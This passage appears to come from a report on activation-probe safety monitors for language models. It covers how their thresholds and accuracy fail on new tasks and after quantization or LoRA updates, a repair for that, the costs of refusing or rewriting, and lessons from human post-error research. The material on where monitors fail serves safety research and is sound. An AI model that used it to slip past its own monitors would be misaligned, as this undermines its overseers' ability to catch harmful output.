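A threshold can stop working on new kinds of input. In the test with hidden instructions, Gao set thresholds for a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, but the main monitors had rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on new tasks. If the new tasks had resembled those used to set the threshold, there would have been only about a 0.2% chance of a rate of 18.7% or more.

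Updating the model can also make a probe less accurate. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models without changing the probes. The two main kinds of update were *quantization*, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory to run, and *LoRA*, which fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights that developers can keep separate or merge into the model. *QLoRA* applies LoRA to a quantized model. Across the models, updates, four kinds of monitor, six layers and several training runs, the study covered 2,520 combinations.

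| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three types | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization, unlike fine-tuning, is meant to keep a model's outputs the same, which seems to keep its hidden states similar too. How much AUROC fell also depended on what the probe detected. It fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for personal information, 36% for harmfulness and 8% for requests that a model should refuse. For harmfulness, the median fall in AUROC was only 0.024, but the median detection rate at 1% false alarms fell by 10 percentage points, which a developer who watched only AUROC could easily miss.

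The information was usually still in the updated model. New probes trained on its hidden states recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a transformation A that maps the new hidden states back to the old ones. The original probe then takes Ah′ as input instead of the new hidden state h′.

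Duan tested this repair on 216 combinations, of which 111 needed it, and counted all of those as repaired. The standard was lenient, requiring only that the probe recover half the lost AUROC or exceed 0.70, but typical results were much better. For harmfulness, AUROC returned to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951 before the updates. However, AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so a developer would still need to check how many false alarms the repaired probe raises at the old threshold.

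Other probes have survived fine-tuning better, including the header probe of Zhang, Estornell and colleagues. After fine-tuning a model to read text in ciphers, He and colleagues found that their original probe detected harmful requests in those ciphers with an AUROC of up to 0.989. Duan's probes each read one layer at the last token of the prompt, while the probe from He and colleagues reads all the layers, which may make it less sensitive to changes in any one of them.

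### Matching the response to the risk

Stopping the answer is only one possible response, and each alternative has different costs when the monitor is wrong.

| Response | If the answer was harmless | If the answer was harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down and re-check | The user waits, and the system uses more computation | The second check may miss the harm, or harmful text may reach the user before it finishes |
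| Rewrite a passage | The rewrite may remove correct or useful text | The new passage may still be harmful |
| Refuse | The user gets no answer | The harm stops, except for text the user has already seen |
| Hand over to a person | A reviewer spends time on it, and the user waits longer and loses some privacy | The harm stops if the software holds the answer until the review |

A monitor can act on weaker evidence when its response does less harm if the alarm is false. Suppose L is still 50 times C, the loss from a needless refusal. A needless rewrite loses 0.1C, and rewriting a harmful passage removes the harm 80% of the time. The expected losses are then 50pC for doing nothing, 0.1(1 − p)C + 10pC for rewriting and (1 − p)C for refusing. Rewriting is best when p is between about 0.25% and 8.3%. The software should let the answer continue below that range and refuse above it. This fits the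 idea of Shenhav and colleagues that control should be just strong enough for the task.

Some needless interventions do more harm than they seem to. An unnecessary reset may delay an answer by only a second, but Theron found that needless doubt made models abandon correct solutions.

Re-checking is useful over a wider range of probabilities. If a second check costs R and is always right, it is worth making when R is less than both pL and (1 − p)C, which means p lies between R/L and 1 − R/C. With L = 50C and R = 0.1C, the range is 0.2% to 90%, although it is narrower if the second check makes mistakes. This is why systems that combine a cheap probe with a more expensive model, such as Kramár and colleagues' system, use two thresholds and re-check only the cases in between. Their system cost about a fiftieth as much as sending everything to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

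Human review suits rare cases with high stakes. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each of the 1,094 alarms in the base-rate example, the work would take 91 hours and find 95 harmful answers. Review makes more sense after a second automatic check, or before an agent takes an action it can't reverse.

Developers can also choose a response for each type of harm. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier to detect simple elements in the model's hidden states, such as making a threat or telling someone to click a link. Written rules combine these elements and specify what to do. For example, one rule makes the model refuse if it is creating content that tells the reader to click something, grant access or give personal information. Other rules can stop the model, replace its output with a prepared reply or steer its hidden states. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested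 only how well the rules detect violations, so their results don't show which response works best.

### Becoming more cautious after an error

People tend to respond more slowly just after a mistake, an effect called *post-error slowing*. The traditional explanation is that they raise their threshold and wait for more evidence before responding. If so, they should also become more accurate, but experiments have found mixed results on whether they do.

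Adkins, Zhang and Lee (2024), in *People are more error-prone after committing an error*, fixed the time of response so that participants could not slow down. Participants had to press one of four keys two seconds into each trial, and a symbol showing which key to press appeared at a random time before that. When they had more than a second to process the symbol, they were less accurate after an error than after a correct response. They also tended to repeat the previous mistake.

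A model fitted to the results suggested that after an error, people prepared responses as quickly as before but were less likely to carry out the correct one. With no pause between trials, the estimated probability of carrying out a prepared response fell from 0.96 after a correct response to 0.91 after an error. In the first two experiments, which had a one-second pause, it fell by only one or two percentage points. Adkins and colleagues suggest that slowing down may compensate for this, but their participants couldn't slow down, so the experiments don't show whether it does.

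Accuracy sometimes improves when people can choose their own timing. *Context Specificity of Post-Error and Post-Conflict Cognitive Control Adjustments*, a study of the Simon and Stroop tasks, found that accuracy after errors stayed the same or rose. In *Post-error slowing in sequential action*, young adults typed short key sequences correctly 98% of the time after an error and 96% after a correct sequence, though the effect differed between age groups. *Post-error Slowing Reflects the Joint Impact of Adaptive and Maladaptive Processes* (Fievez, Derosiere and colleagues, 2022) proposed that the outcome depends on whether the task encourages speed or caution.

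How much people appear to slow down after an error depends on how researchers measure it. *How to measure post-error slowing* (Pfister and Foerster, 2021) showed that comparing responses after an error with those just before it exaggerates the effect, because people often speed up before they make a mistake.

The threshold rule gives a reason to make a language model's monitor more sensitive after a confirmed error. Suppose one harmful request from a user raises the chance that the next is harmful from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The monitor should still interrupt when the probability of harm exceeds 2%, but much weaker evidence is now enough. For the probe trained on balanced data, the score needed would fall from about 0.95 to 0.15.

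Current designs do only part of this. SafeRI keeps its correction on for several tokens after an alarm, but the threshold for the next alarm stays the same. GAVEL can look for a rule's elements over a whole conversation, so after one element has appeared, the rule may need only the remaining ones to trigger, but it does not become stricter after a violation. The probes tested by Kramár and colleagues and by Gao also use thresholds set in advance.

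A monitor that did adjust its threshold would need to distinguish confirmed errors from alarms. In the base-rate example, more than nine in ten alarms are false, so lowering the threshold after every alarm would mostly affect people who had asked for nothing harmful. The monitor would then raise more false alarms in their conversations, and each one would lower the threshold further.

A more sensitive monitor also doesn't reduce the model's chance of making another mistake. Sinha and colleagues found that models without a reasoning stage became less accurate as mistakes accumulated in the conversation. For such a model, removing the mistake from its context may help more than changing the monitor's threshold.
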